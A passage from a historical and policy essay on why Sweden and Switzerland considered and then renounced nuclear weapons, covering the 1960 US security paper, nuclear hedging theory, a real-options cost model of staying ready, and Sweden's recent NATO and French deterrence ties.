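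A small arsenal also has to survive a first strike. If an enemy can destroy it on the ground, the enemy has a reason to attack early, and the owner has a reason to use the weapons before losing them. Sweden's air force partly solved this problem by operating from many small, scattered bases. One version of the 1962 programme also included submarines, which are much harder to find. Switzerland had far less room, and its General Staff wanted the Mirage to carry the bombs, so an enemy would have needed to destroy only the airfields the Mirage could use.

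Using the weapons at home would have harmed the people they were meant to defend, but Sweden could have attacked an invasion fleet at sea without hitting its own towns. It also worked on a missile, the RB 330, that could have carried a 300-kilogram charge to ports across the Baltic, according to the Finnish defence blog Corporal Frisk. Many of those ports were on Soviet soil, however. Striking them would have invited retaliation against Swedish cities, and a hundred tactical weapons could not have matched the Soviet Union's response.

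The alternative was to wait until the invaders were in Sweden. That might have been bearable in the thinly populated north, but it would have been much worse on the southern coast. Advocates could fairly reply that Western nuclear strikes on the same troops would do as much damage, and that a Swedish commander would probably choose targets more carefully. The reply is less convincing for Switzerland, a small and crowded country whose General Staff had asked for bombs at least three times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

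Another argument was that a Swedish bomb would encourage other countries to build their own. Erlander told the Social Democratic party board in February 1956 that a Swedish decision to build one would probably have this effect and would complicate disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to Jonter, the Americans also feared that if a peaceful democracy like Sweden went ahead, many others might follow.

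Bindschedler's note is unusually direct evidence that a Swedish bomb could have influenced other states' decisions. He told Sweden's ambassador that Switzerland would face the question of acquiring nuclear weapons once the three-power monopoly ended, and in 1958 a Swedish bomb would have ended it. Supporters of a bomb could answer that states make such decisions for their own reasons, and France certainly did not wait for Sweden. But if West Germany had followed Sweden, there would have been another nuclear power on the Baltic. It would have been less dangerous than the Soviet Union, but Sweden would still have suffered some of the harm from its own decision.

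### Erlander's change of mind

In 1961 Erlander told the foreign minister, Östen Undén, that a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable and reduce international security. In his memoirs he wrote that it had taken him years of reading, discussion and thought to reach a position that satisfied him. He published that account in 1976, after Sweden had abandoned nuclear weapons, so he may have made his reasoning look steadier than it was. He also had a political reason to change his position, because the issue threatened to split his party.

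Erlander had been counting on Western help since the late 1940s, when he still wanted a bomb, so the prospect of that help cannot by itself explain his reversal. In 1948 he wanted the Defence Staff to study whether American aircraft could use Swedish bases, according to the Commission on Neutrality Policy. By 1961 he had changed his estimate of what the bomb itself would do. He and Undén also wanted Sweden to seek security through disarmament, and Undén chose Alva Myrdal, a Social Democrat and diplomat, to lead the work. In 1962 Sweden joined the new disarmament committee in Geneva, where a Swedish weapons programme would have been very awkward.

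At the same time, the United States was moving away from massive retaliation, the doctrine under which it had threatened to answer a Soviet attack with an overwhelming nuclear strike at the start of the war. The change came under the Kennedy administration, which took office in January 1961, and Jonter finds that it led Swedish planners to reconsider nuclear weapons generally. The Nuclear Device Group still thought in 1962 that the benefits outweighed the risks, but it now expected commanders to use the weapons on a smaller scale and to decide case by case. That made it less clear what a hundred of them would achieve.

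The new doctrine made a Swedish bomb harder to use. If the great powers fought for weeks with conventional weapons, Sweden would have to go nuclear first, against an enemy with far more warheads. But it also made Western help less certain, because strategic bombing, the help Sweden had counted on most, might now come late or not at all. This was close to the war Swedlund had feared in 1957, and it should have made an independent weapon more attractive. Swedish planners seem to have given more weight to the difficulty of using a bomb than to the doubt about Western help, and stronger conventional forces were a sensible response to both.

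A bomb would also have added less as Sweden's position without one improved. West Germany had built up a navy in the Baltic, and NATO created a joint command there in 1962. The Soviet navy was shifting its strength from the Baltic to the far north. Sweden itself had expanded its strike aircraft force and formed modern armoured brigades. In 1965 the Supreme Commander still thought Sweden might need outside help, but no longer treated it as an immediate need in every war.

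### The American paper of 1960

That year, the United States adopted a policy for Sweden in a secret paper of its National Security Council, where the president and senior officials decide on security matters. American officials were to discourage Sweden from acquiring nuclear weapons and were not to supply any warheads. They were also to plan to help Sweden if the Soviet Union attacked.

The promise of help was controversial in Washington. The first draft said simply that the United States should be prepared to defend Sweden. When the Council met on 1 April, the secretary of state, Christian Herter, asked how the United States could do so without telling Sweden and the NATO allies in advance. He also objected that Sweden would gain a great deal and give nothing in return. President Eisenhower was more sympathetic. He thought that neutrality was the only policy open to Sweden, and that a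 Soviet attack on it would bring war in central Europe.

The Council removed the paragraph and approved the rest on 6 April. Jonter gives that date for the promise, but the records used by the Commission on Neutrality Policy show that Eisenhower approved the final wording on 10 November. If the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden in a general war, the United States would assist Sweden as long as this did not interfere with American commitments to NATO. If the Soviet Union attacked only Sweden, the United States would "be prepared to come to the assistance of Sweden" as part of a response by NATO or the United Nations.

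The commitment was weaker in the second case, an isolated attack, because the Soviet Union could veto action by the UN Security Council and a NATO response would have needed agreement among fifteen governments. The American military chiefs had proposed acting alone if necessary, but Eisenhower chose the more cautious text. His choice may not have mattered much, because the State Department thought an isolated attack very unlikely. But neither part of the text promised that the United States would use nuclear weapons for Sweden, at least in the passages that had been declassified by 1994. Assistance could have meant aircraft, fuel or ammunition.

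Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government of the promise. If nobody did, ministers could not have weighed it against a bomb, and it cannot have caused the renunciation directly. Secrecy also made the promise less useful as a deterrent, because the Soviet Union could not be deterred by a commitment it did not know about, although it might well have guessed that the Americans would act. A general American policy of the time had recommended disclosing such intentions in suitable cases to discourage limited attacks. Herter's objections help explain why the Americans did not disclose theirs for Sweden. An open promise would have given a neutral country much of what NATO members had accepted obligations to get.

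### Did Swedish officers assume an American umbrella?

Jonter thinks that the Swedish military command sensed a change in American attitudes and concluded that Sweden was under the American nuclear umbrella, meaning that the United States would protect it by threatening to use American nuclear weapons. In his view, this belief made it easier for the officers and the Conservative Party to give up the bomb. Cole (1994), in *Sweden Without the Bomb*, also says that Sweden assumed it had such protection, and calls this "a most astonishing logic".

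The Commission on Neutrality Policy concluded more cautiously that the Western powers had given Sweden no guarantee, but that the United States appeared fully intent on helping. It could not establish whether anyone in Sweden had perceived that intention. The commission searched archives in several countries and gathered information from more than 200 people, but Swedish officials had thinned out the military files and most American documents from the 1960s were still secret. Cole had given the commission a large collection of American documents, so its account is not fully independent of Cole's. Jonter, writing a quarter of a century later, still says only that the officers "seem" to have drawn their conclusion.

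Some of the commission's own findings support Jonter. In the late 1950s, Sweden's military attachés in Washington noticed that American officers had become much more open with them. The United States also began selling Sweden missiles. In the early 1960s, the Defence Staff had a secure telex link to the American air force headquarters in Wiesbaden. About thirty Swedish officers had secret wartime assignments connected with foreign forces.

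The runways are perhaps the best evidence. Sweden built some of them, mostly near the east coast, longer and wider than its own aircraft needed. The commission thought the most likely purpose was to let damaged Western bombers land on their way back from the Soviet Union. The expense would have made little sense unless Swedish planners expected those bombers to be flying.

The preparations fitted the older idea of indirect help, in which the West would attack Soviet bases for its own reasons and Sweden would benefit. They don't show that the Swedes expected the bombers to fly for Sweden's sake. The commission found no joint war plans, and NATO officers had told Swedish colleagues in private that the alliance had no plans for direct armed support. Swedish officers had also expected help from Western bombing since at least 1953, when they were still asking for a bomb, so that expectation alone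 cannot explain why they changed their minds. Jonter's claim therefore depends on the officers having become more confident of that help around 1960, and the evidence for that is suggestive but thin.

A parliamentary defence committee gave the clearest statement of the umbrella idea in 1968, when it recommended against Swedish nuclear weapons. It reasoned that an attack on Sweden would almost certainly be part of a larger war, so anyone planning an attack would have to allow for a nuclear response from another great power, even though Sweden had no nuclear weapons itself. The committee concluded that Sweden was under the nuclear umbrella in much the same way as its neighbours. Its chairman, Karl Frithiofson, repeated this in a newspaper and added that Sweden's neutrality made little or no difference.

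This is less astonishing than Cole suggests. The committee argued from the interests of the great powers, much as Eisenhower had done in private, and did not claim that anyone had promised to protect Sweden. The weak point in its argument was the comparison with Denmark and Norway, which had a treaty, joint plans and a say in NATO's decisions. The committee also wrote after the government had refused to prepare for production, so it may have been justifying a choice others had already made.

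The public heard little of this during the main debate over the bomb. In 1959 Erlander told parliament that neutrality ruled out any preparations for military cooperation with members of an alliance. The commission concluded that his statement was deliberately misleading. Many Swedes who opposed a bomb in the polls may therefore have thought that the alternative was to fight alone. If so, they opposed the bomb even though they had been led to overestimate its value.

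### What Switzerland could assume

Switzerland had less need of a promise because of its location. It bordered NATO members on three sides (France, West Germany and Italy), with neutral Austria and Liechtenstein to the east. A Soviet army coming through West Germany would already have been at war with NATO. One coming from Hungary through Austria could have reached the Swiss border without crossing NATO territory, but it would have been advancing towards the alliance's southern flank in Germany and Italy. NATO would have had strong reasons to fight it whether or not its members wanted to defend Switzerland.

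The Swiss could not be sure that help would come early, or that NATO would defend their territory instead of fighting across it. NATO might also have bombed Soviet troops inside Switzerland. In 1960 Herter warned that telling Sweden it was protected would immediately raise the question of defending other countries, and he named Austria. His remarks suggest that Washington had no ready answer for neutral countries in central Europe.

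General Jan Sejna, who defected to the West in 1968, later wrote that the Warsaw Pact's war plan had included a strategic attack on Switzerland from 1963. Stussi-Lauterburg accepts this but notes that the Swiss did not know of such plans at the time. A defector's memoir is not the strongest evidence, and the attack was supposed to follow the outbreak of a wider war, in which NATO would already have been fighting the same enemy.

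Switzerland's position gave it a good deal of protection against the Soviet Union without any country having to offer it. Sweden was more exposed. It faced the Soviet Union directly across the Baltic, and Finland, its neutral neighbour to the east, could not have held off a Soviet army for long. On this comparison, a bomb would have added more to Sweden's security than to Switzerland's. That is consistent with Sweden's greater effort to build one, although its larger uranium reserves and nuclear industry could also explain the difference.

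### From neutrality to NATO

Sweden joined NATO in 2024, two years after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had relied on unwritten protection for decades, but its government no longer thought that was enough in a more dangerous Europe. An unwritten commitment leaves governments free to choose how much they help, as the war in Ukraine had shown. Western governments sent Ukraine weapons and money because they saw an interest in doing so, but they did not send armies to fight for it.

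A treaty also lets allies prepare together in peacetime. The officials had noted in 1956 that foreign fighters could not join Sweden's air defences without extensive preparation, and that neutrality ruled out joint planning. As a NATO member, Sweden can now make those preparations and plan with its allies. In October 2026 it sent Gripen fighters to the alliance's annual nuclear exercise, as announced in Regeringskansliet's *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon* (2026).

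Even a written guarantee depends on the country that gives it. The Local's *Major strategic partnership* (2026) reports that by 2026 several European NATO members doubted that the United States would defend them. That January, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson disclosed that Sweden had held very early talks with France and Britain about nuclear cooperation, according to Breaking Defense's *Sweden eyes Franco-British nuclear weapons cooperation* (2026). The talks had not yet produced concrete proposals, but they were a notable change for a country that had campaigned for disarmament since the 1960s.

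The French talks moved faster. On 2 March President Emmanuel Macron offered European partners a part in what he called forward deterrence. France could temporarily station nuclear-armed aircraft in partner countries, and partners could join its deterrence exercises (Leicester and Corbet, *France to supply Sweden with 4 frigates*, 2026). A Swedish-French nuclear steering group first met on 23 April (Swedish Prime Minister's Office, *Sweden and France held a meeting in the Nuclear Steering Group*, 2026). In late August Macron said that Sweden would help support the scheme. Parliament reappointed Kristersson on 30 November (Oren, *Sweden’s fragile coalition deal returns Kristersson to power*, 2026), so he seems likely to continue this policy.

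Macron has offered no explicit guarantee, and France alone would decide whether to use its weapons, according to Forces News. The French offer resembles the American position of 1960 in that respect. But France has told its partners about its offer, and Russia would be able to see the aircraft and exercises, so the offer could deter an attack in a way that a secret paper in Washington could not. Sweden is treating the offer as an addition to NATO. The Swedish and Danish prime ministers said in a joint statement that NATO membership and the alliance's mutual defence clause, Article 5, remained the foundation, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Sweden and Denmark in dialogue with France on deterrence*.

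Some people in the Nordic countries have also begun to discuss a bomb of their own. The blogger Corporal Frisk thinks Sweden could probably build one faster than any other European country that lacks nuclear weapons, partly because of its earlier programme. The blogger puts the yearly running cost of Britain's nuclear force at about 3.5 billion euros. That would be 14 per cent of a Swedish defence budget set at 3.5 per cent of national income, compared with the 2.7 to 5 per cent that the Nuclear Device Group expected in 1962. Sweden could choose a much smaller force than Britain's, but it would have to build facilities that Britain already has.

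Corporal Frisk also describes a use for a small arsenal that does not appear in the surviving Swedish case of the 1950s. A country can hint that it may use its few bombs so that a friendly superpower steps in to prevent their use. Israel did something like this in the 1973 war, when it prepared its delivery systems in a way that American intelligence would notice. South Africa, which built six bombs, had a similar plan.

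A bomb of this kind is worth having only if a patron can help and would rather help than see the weapons used. It could help Sweden if the United States were hesitating to help, but much less if the United States had lost interest. Sweden would also have to leave the NPT, which could alienate the allies whose help it wanted.

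## Postponing the decision, and what that was worth

By 1961 Sweden's prime minister thought a bomb would make the country less safe, yet his government kept to its policy of freedom of action and did not rule one out until 1968. Switzerland also put off a final answer, and kept a small committee on nuclear weapons for eleven years after ratifying the NPT. Waiting was worth a good deal to Sweden's government, which expected to know more later, and it was also politically convenient.

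### Two programmes for parliament

FOA completed plans for two research programmes on 4 July 1958, and parliament chose between them that month. The device programme would have led to a bomb and cost about 120 million kronor between 1959 and 1965. If Sweden decided to go ahead in July 1959, FOA expected to have 10 kilograms of plutonium in 1965 and a finished prototype in 1966. The protection programme would cost about 100 million kronor and study how an enemy might use nuclear weapons and what that meant for Swedish tactics, tanks and fortifications.

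The programmes overlapped a great deal. To work out what a nuclear weapon does to a tank or a shelter, researchers need to know roughly how the weapon works. Even the protection programme included making plutonium, although the plutonium did not have to be pure enough for a bomb.

The government recommended the protection programme. It argued that the technical work was not advanced enough for a decision, and that if the world became more dangerous, Sweden would have lost little time by waiting. Parliament agreed. Under the bill, research aimed directly at designing atomic weapons would need a new vote.

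The technical argument was partly an excuse, since FOA thought parliament could now decide and had drawn up two programmes for that reason. But the government had some reason to wait, because Sweden could not make bombs without a large reactor and in 1958 was years away from having one.

### Holding a party together

Tage Erlander's more urgent problem was his own party, the Social Democrats. Its leading members disagreed about nuclear weapons, it had a pacifist wing, and its women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became the strongest voice against the bomb. Among the other parties in 1955, the Conservatives wanted nuclear weapons, the Liberals leaned towards them, and the Centre Party had no position.

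The government first met on the subject in November 1955, more than seven years after FOA's first cost study. The Social Democratic party board took it up the following February. Erlander, who had sounded out both camps beforehand, proposed leaving the decision open. He was worried about disarmament, and he also argued that the government knew too little about production. Thorsson replied that her federation would oppose the bomb in public, and walked out with Ulla Lindström, a cabinet minister. The board nevertheless agreed to wait until 1958.

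Jonter explains that both camps could accept the delay because each expected to gain from it. Opponents would have time to campaign and to work for disarmament, while supporters could proceed with technical preparations. The opponents made much better use of the time.

When parliament voted in 1958, the Liberals and the Centre Party agreed that a decision was premature. The Conservatives still wanted tactical weapons but did not insist on a final decision. That December Erlander announced a party committee, which he chaired, with members from both sides. It reported a year later that parliament need not decide on design research before 1963 at the earliest, and that by the mid-1960s events abroad should show whether Sweden could be safe without nuclear arms. Erlander kept his own growing doubts from the public and even from other leading Social Democrats.

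Outside parliament, 21 authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition in 1958 that grew into a national campaign. The organisers sent well-known academics and cultural figures to speak at debates. They barred communists from speaking for the campaign so that opponents could not use them to discredit it. Trade unions, churches and temperance societies also publicly opposed the bomb. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959.

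Between the polls of 1957 and 1965, support for a national bomb fell from 40 to 17 per cent and opposition rose from 36 to 69 per cent. The undecided share fell only from 24 to 14 per cent, so many former supporters must have changed their minds. Two polls cannot show why they did, though the campaign probably helped. Sweden had also taken up a prominent role in disarmament during those years.

Sweden's policy of freedom of action was supposed to keep a bomb possible, but every year of waiting made it harder for a Social Democratic government to choose one, which the policy's military supporters cannot have wanted.

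### Whether FOA kept to its limits

After Parliament's vote, FOA could not do research aimed at making nuclear weapons, but it was supposed to collect the information that politicians would need to decide whether to make them. The defence minister, Sven Andersson, turned down FOA's request in 1960 but also wrote that the existing rules were too narrow. The directive that followed allowed broader work on the effects and military use of nuclear weapons. It still banned research directed towards "basic technical and economic information for the manufacture and testing of nuclear weapons".

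A quarter-century later, Swedes were arguing about whether FOA had obeyed. In 1985 the journalist Christer Larsson claimed in the magazine *Ny Teknik* that a small circle of ministers, officers and researchers had misled parliament and part of the government. He wrote that they had secretly pursued plutonium production, weapon design and component manufacture, and that by 1965 Sweden was six months from its first bomb.

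The government asked Olof Forssberg, the head of the defence ministry's legal secretariat, to investigate. In 1987 he rejected Larsson's account on almost every point. He read the 1958 decision as banning only research aimed directly at design, so FOA could use whatever it learned about weapons from protection work. He concluded that FOA had followed its instructions and that the government had kept parliament informed. But he also confirmed that preserving the freedom to make nuclear weapons had been an important secondary motive until 1968.

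Jonter took a position between the two. He considered Larsson's six-month timeline impossible, because Sweden would first have had to build a reprocessing plant and acquire enough uranium and heavy water not subject to inspection. He also doubted that anyone had deceived parliament, whose defence committee was entitled to see the secret material, though most members never looked into it.

But Forssberg's verdict was too generous. In September 1959 FOA had asked AB Atomenergi to investigate the technical and economic conditions for producing weapons-grade plutonium from Swedish uranium. During 1960 the company delivered detailed reports on a plutonium factory, including its cost, staffing and location. This seems to be the same information that the directive told FOA not to seek.

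FOA's defenders can reply that it may have been acting for the Supreme Commander, whom the directive did not bind, or that the directive can be read as banning research meant to produce such information, but not the use of existing knowledge to write a report. Jonter considered both replies and asked what purpose the limits served if FOA could avoid them by working for a different client or interpreting the directive cleverly. Anders Fröman, a former FOA researcher who had helped to declassify the files, read Jonter's draft and still disagreed with his analysis of protection research.

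The argument covers only the four years from July 1958 to June 1962. After that, the government left the ban out of its directives. Forssberg thought this was because the ban fitted badly with freedom of action. Jonter suspects that ministers wanted to avoid asking parliament for wider powers while opposition was growing. Ministers may well have had both reasons.

The files contain no evidence that FOA was secretly building a bomb. It used about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in all its research, less than an eighth of what it thought one weapon needed. The clearest breach that Jonter found was a study of how to make plutonium and what it would cost. The government needed such studies to make an informed decision later, so a strict reading of the rules would have defeated much of the purpose of waiting.

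### The price of keeping the choice open

Freedom of action cost Sweden little as long as the civilian programme seemed likely to provide most of what a bomb would need. That changed when American enriched uranium became the obvious fuel for the Marviken reactor. Sweden could have switched the reactor to natural uranium later, but military planners noted that this would be slow, expensive and almost impossible to hide.

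Swedish officials wondered whether the United States was deliberately keeping the price of nuclear fuel low, and in January 1963 Jan Rydberg of FOA asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg denied any political motive. Jonter left the question open in his 2001 report, but by 2019 he had concluded that Washington lowered the price partly to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Cheap fuel did more than any vote in parliament to separate Sweden's civilian programme from the bomb.

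Sweden would now have to pay separately if it still wanted to be able to build a bomb. In March 1965 the military chiefs complained that freedom of action was too vague to plan by. They wanted to start designing the plants and storing raw materials, so that production could begin sooner if parliament ever approved it. By May they had estimated that construction work and storage would cost 50 million kronor, less than 3 per cent of the 1,950 million they expected a full programme to cost.

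The government would not pay for readiness even on a small scale. FOA requested 6 million kronor for 1966, and the government granted 3 million, all for purposes other than readiness. The chief of the defence staff had already suggested that if the government refused to fund readiness, it might be time to cut nuclear weapons research. His suggestion was sensible, because research alone could not preserve the option once nobody was preparing to use it.

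The Supreme Commander, Torsten Rapp, kept asking for money. Erlander had privately decided against a bomb and kept delaying any decision on the funds, according to the National Security Archive's *Will Sweden Go Nuclear?*. Meanwhile, the industrial plans that could have supported a weapons programme were shrinking. AB Atomenergi began trial operation of a uranium works at Ranstad in 1965, but it never became the large producer the company had planned. The company also dropped its plans for a reprocessing plant, for which it had already bought land. At a planning conference in March 1967, FOA's staff treated freedom of action as obsolete. Parliament then passed the 1968 defence bill, which stated that acquiring nuclear weapons was not in Sweden's interest.

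The delay had brought Sweden only slightly closer to a bomb. In 1958 FOA expected a prototype seven years after a decision to go ahead. In 1965 the planners thought they would need five and a half years to begin production, but in his request of May 1966 Rapp again assumed about seven. The estimates do not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest a gain of a year or two at best.

Jonter is more optimistic about how quickly Sweden could have built a weapon. He uses a scale devised by the political scientist Stephen Meyer, on which a state with an advanced nuclear infrastructure can make its first weapon within two years. Jonter thinks Sweden had reached that level by the mid-1960s. But Meyer's scale requires such a state to have either an enrichment plant or both a plutonium-producing reactor and the means of reprocessing its fuel, and Sweden had neither an enrichment plant nor a reprocessing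 plant. The Swedish planners' estimate of five and a half years looks more realistic, although some of the difference arises because they were preparing for a hundred weapons instead of one.

### The Swiss working committee

Switzerland kept its option open longer and spent almost nothing on it. On 30 April 1969, seven months before the country signed the NPT, the Military Department set up a Working Committee for Nuclear Issues, with a scientific advisory council, to maintain enough expertise for Switzerland to count as a threshold state. Stussi-Lauterburg regards this as the only nuclear option left once the government had decided to sign.

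The committee met 27 times in almost twenty years. From 1970 to 1972 its expenses were 67,949 francs, or about 23,000 a year, including the salaries of two physicists who sat on the advisory council for part of that time. In 1968 the General Staff had expected a nuclear force to cost at least 100 million francs a year, more than 4,000 times as much.

Switzerland spent this money on studies. The committee's guiding document from 1977, edited by the senior staff officer Josef Feldmann, argued that the country should take every step the NPT allowed to gain and keep threshold status. In 1979 the Chief of the General Staff, Hans Senn, told the committee to keep updating a technical study of how Switzerland could become a threshold state. This implies that it was not one yet. Senn also wanted the committee to request action in good time if political or technical developments completely changed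 the situation.

Switzerland's practical capabilities were shrinking at the same time. Senn's predecessor, Johann Jakob Vischer, had accepted the closure of the Diorit research reactor as militarily harmless, although work on it had trained the kind of specialists a weapons programme would need. Vischer preferred to concentrate on enrichment, but the finance administration had already refused to pay for centrifuges. He also complained that he saw no clear will to become a threshold state, at least within the government.

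The committee did not even keep track of the country's uranium. They discussed several times how Switzerland might buy natural uranium and store it as a precaution, but nobody mentioned the five and a half tonnes that the army already had at Wimmis. In 1981 the government put the stock under international control.

In 1985 the West German military attaché asked for copies of some of the committee's studies, and knew their authors and titles. The request was rather ironic, because a West German bomb was one of the main dangers the Swiss option was supposed to guard against. The committee's technical secretary was not surprised and proposed to hand over part of the material in exchange for something from the German side. Stussi-Lauterburg infers that other countries were also preparing, at least on paper, for the collapse of the NPT.

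By then the committee's members doubted that it had a purpose. People running other military projects, such as protection against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, had begun to use the committee for official backing. On the last day of 1985 its chairman, Gérard de Loës, asked the military minister, Jean-Pascal Delamuraz, to have the government confirm that Switzerland still wanted to be a threshold state. Delamuraz showed little interest. The members eventually voted to dissolve the committee, with one abstention, and the minister Arnold Koller approved the dissolution on 1 November 1988.

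### Hedging

Political scientists call this kind of behaviour nuclear hedging. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* uses the term for a national strategy between pursuing nuclear weapons and rolling a programme back, in which a state keeps a workable way of getting a bomb without building one. Narang's *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) instead counts hedging as one of four ways of pursuing the bomb, alongside sprinting for it openly, hiding the work, and building it under a great power's protection.

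Narang later divided hedging into three types in a book, *Seeking the Bomb*, as Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, explains:

- A technical hedger faces no acute threat and develops useful technology without any stated plan to build weapons.
- An insurance hedger faces a threat but has a formal guarantee from a great power, and lets it be known that it may build a bomb if its situation changes.
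- A hard hedger faces a threat without such a guarantee, and holds back because its own politicians cannot agree. Its position is "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never".

MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* classes both Sweden and Switzerland as hard hedgers. Sweden fits the description closely from 1958 until the mid-1960s. It had no formal security guarantee, it lay across the Baltic from the Soviet Union, and its governing party could not agree on whether to build a bomb.

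Switzerland is harder to classify. Bindschedler's 1958 condition, that the three nuclear powers would first have to lose their monopoly, fits insurance hedging, except that Switzerland had no guarantor to lose. The 1969 working committee looks more like technical hedging, though it involved little technology.

Levite and Narang differ on whether a state that hedges is still seeking the bomb, and for Sweden the answer depends on which leader one considers. Rapp saw freedom of action as a way to get nuclear weapons later, while Erlander, at least from 1961, saw it as a way to forgo them without splitting his party. The policy served both men for several years, so an observer can infer little from it about Sweden's intentions.

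Levite (2019) argues in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that analysts have often seen work that appeared to be aimed at a bomb and assumed that the state wanted one, when it had some other motive. Seaborg nearly made this mistake in 1963. He could not understand why Sweden wanted to use natural uranium and heavy water when American fuel was so cheap, and he asked Rydberg whether it was planning nuclear weapons. Rydberg said there was no such programme, but that protection research would be useful if Sweden ever decided to have one. This was true, but an official of a country that did intend to build a bomb could have said the same.

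Being close to having a bomb may also have some value in itself. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, thinks states on the brink of having nuclear weapons seem to gain at least some power to deter. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* argues that being this close can increase a state's influence in some conditions and cause instability in others.

Sweden's policy was public, so the Soviet Union could take it into account, but a bomb more than five years away could hardly deter an imminent attack. The Swiss committee worked in secret, with no plants and a tiny budget, so it probably deterred nobody. Its value was the time its studies might have saved if the NPT had collapsed.

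### A worked example

The Swedish chiefs wanted to buy the ability to decide later, when more would be known. Economists call the worth of that ability option value, an idea that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck did much to establish in the study of investment. A company that builds a factory usually cannot get its money back if demand turns out to be poor, and by building today it gives up the chance to wait and find out. It should therefore count the lost option as part of the cost, and may be right to wait even when the factory looks profitable.

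*Real Options* expresses the full value of a project as its ordinary net value if managers stick to the original plan, plus the value of being able to change course. This reasoning suits a nuclear weapons programme quite well, because a state cannot recover most of the money it puts into a reprocessing plant and does not know how dangerous the world will be in ten years.

Suppose a state can build a bomb programme for 1,950 million kronor, or spend 50 million on readiness and decide later. Both figures come from Sweden's planning in 1965, and the rest are invented. There is a 20 per cent chance that a grave threat will appear. Compared with having no bomb, the weapons would be worth 4,000 million kronor to the state if the threat appears and 500 million if it does not. The state will learn whether the threat will appear before it has to decide.

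| Choice | Net value with a grave threat (20%) | Net value without one (80%) | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 2,050 | –1,450 | –750 |
| Pay for readiness and wait | 2,000 | –50 | 360 |
| Renounce | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*All values in millions of kronor.*

Building now is a bad bargain, because the state will probably spend 1,950 million on something worth 500 million. If it waits, it builds only if a threat appears, and then gains 2,050 million from the weapons, minus the 50 million it has already paid for readiness. If no threat appears, it loses only the 50 million. Waiting is worth 360 million on average, so this imaginary state should accept no less than that for giving up the option.

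In *Real Options* terms, the project's ordinary value is –750 million, and the freedom to change course adds 1,110 million. Almost all of that added value comes from avoiding an expensive mistake in a peaceful world. A state can therefore have a good reason to stay ready to build a bomb even when building one would be foolish.

Readiness pays for itself if the chance of a threat is above 2.4 per cent, since 2.4 per cent of 2,050 million is about 50 million. Building at once is better only if that chance is above about 97 per cent, so readiness is the best choice across most of the range.

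The case for paying to stay ready depends much more on what the bomb would be worth if the threat came. With a 20 per cent chance of a threat, readiness is worth its cost only if the weapons would be worth at least 2,200 million when the threat came. If they would be worth less than the 1,950 million they cost to build, the state would never build them, and paying to stay ready would be a waste however likely the threat was. By 1961 Erlander saw the bomb as a danger to Sweden, so refusing to pay for readiness was consistent with his view, even if he thought a grave threat quite likely.

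The model leaves out several things that matter, most obviously the time needed to build the weapons. It assumes that they will be ready when the threat arrives, but Sweden would have needed at least five and a half years' warning. If only half of all grave threats gave enough warning, the value of waiting would fall from 360 to 155 million, and if only one in eight did, it would be roughly zero. The 50 million was meant to shorten the building time, so it would have given some protection against a late warning, but the planners could not have cut that time to a few months.

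The calculation also leaves out discounting, which gives future gains less weight than present ones. If the threat would appear in ten years and the state discounts at 4 per cent a year, the expected gain from building in time falls from 410 to 277 million. Waiting would then be worth 227 million after the 50 million payment for readiness. Readiness would cost more than that single payment, because the state would have to keep specialists employed for those ten years. But it could spend up to another 227 million, in present value, before renouncing became the better choice.

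The risk of pre-emption is harder to quantify. A state that waits has to start building weapons when the danger is greatest, and an enemy who notices may attack before they are ready. In the worst case, starting to build them would bring on the war they were meant to prevent. Sweden would have been especially exposed because anyone could see Marviken, and Swedish planners doubted they could hide a switch to natural uranium.

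There is no record that any Swedish or Swiss official calculated this way. The Swedish chiefs asked for 50 million kronor without estimating how likely they were to need the bomb, and the government refused without saying what it thought the option was worth. The Swiss spending came closest to what the model would justify. Their committee cost 23,000 francs a year, which would have been worth paying even if the chance of a German bomb and a broken treaty had been tiny, provided its studies would have been of any use.

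## Whether the renunciations were unpaid, and what they show about value

In the worked example, the state should accept no less than 360 million kronor for giving up its option to build a bomb. Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs without negotiating any payment. They may still have valued the option, because a government can receive things other than money in return, and it may also agree because it fears what will happen if it refuses.

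### Payments, benefits, prices and threats

Suppose a homeowner has the right to add a storey that would block a neighbour's view. If the neighbour gives the owner 10,000 francs to sign that right away, the money is a payment. If the neighbour already clears snow from the whole street, the owner benefits whether or not they sign. The neighbour could also sell the owner a garden room at half price. The cheaper space might make the owner lose interest in the new storey, but the owner could still buy the garden room and build upwards as well. Finally, the neighbour could threaten to stop clearing the snow unless the owner signs.

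An owner who gives in to a threat may lose something valuable and get nothing new for it. A neighbour can quite easily turn a benefit into a threat by making it conditional, as happened with Switzerland's supply of nuclear fuel.

### What Sweden got

Cheap American uranium was a change in price rather than a payment for renouncing weapons. According to Jonter, the United States lowered the price of enriched uranium at the end of the 1950s, which made light-water reactors, which use ordinary water, much cheaper to run. Their used fuel is also a poorer source of bomb material than fuel from heavy-water reactors. Buyers of American uranium promised not to use it for weapons, but the promise covered only the uranium they bought. Until it joined the NPT, Sweden could therefore have run its power stations on American fuel and made bombs from its own uranium.

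The discount therefore did not buy a renunciation. It left a weapons programme to pay for its own uranium and heavy water, which made a bomb less attractive but probably not worthless. In the worked example, the cost of building the weapons would have to rise from 1,950 to 3,750 million kronor before the option lost all its value.

Glenn Seaborg's 1963 conversation with Jan Rydberg of FOA is further evidence against a bargain. Anyone who offers a payment has to tell the other side what it is for, but Seaborg denied that the low price had a political purpose. There is also no sign that he offered anything in return for a promise not to build nuclear weapons. Even if Washington was using the price to prevent a Swedish bomb, it did not need Sweden's agreement to do so.

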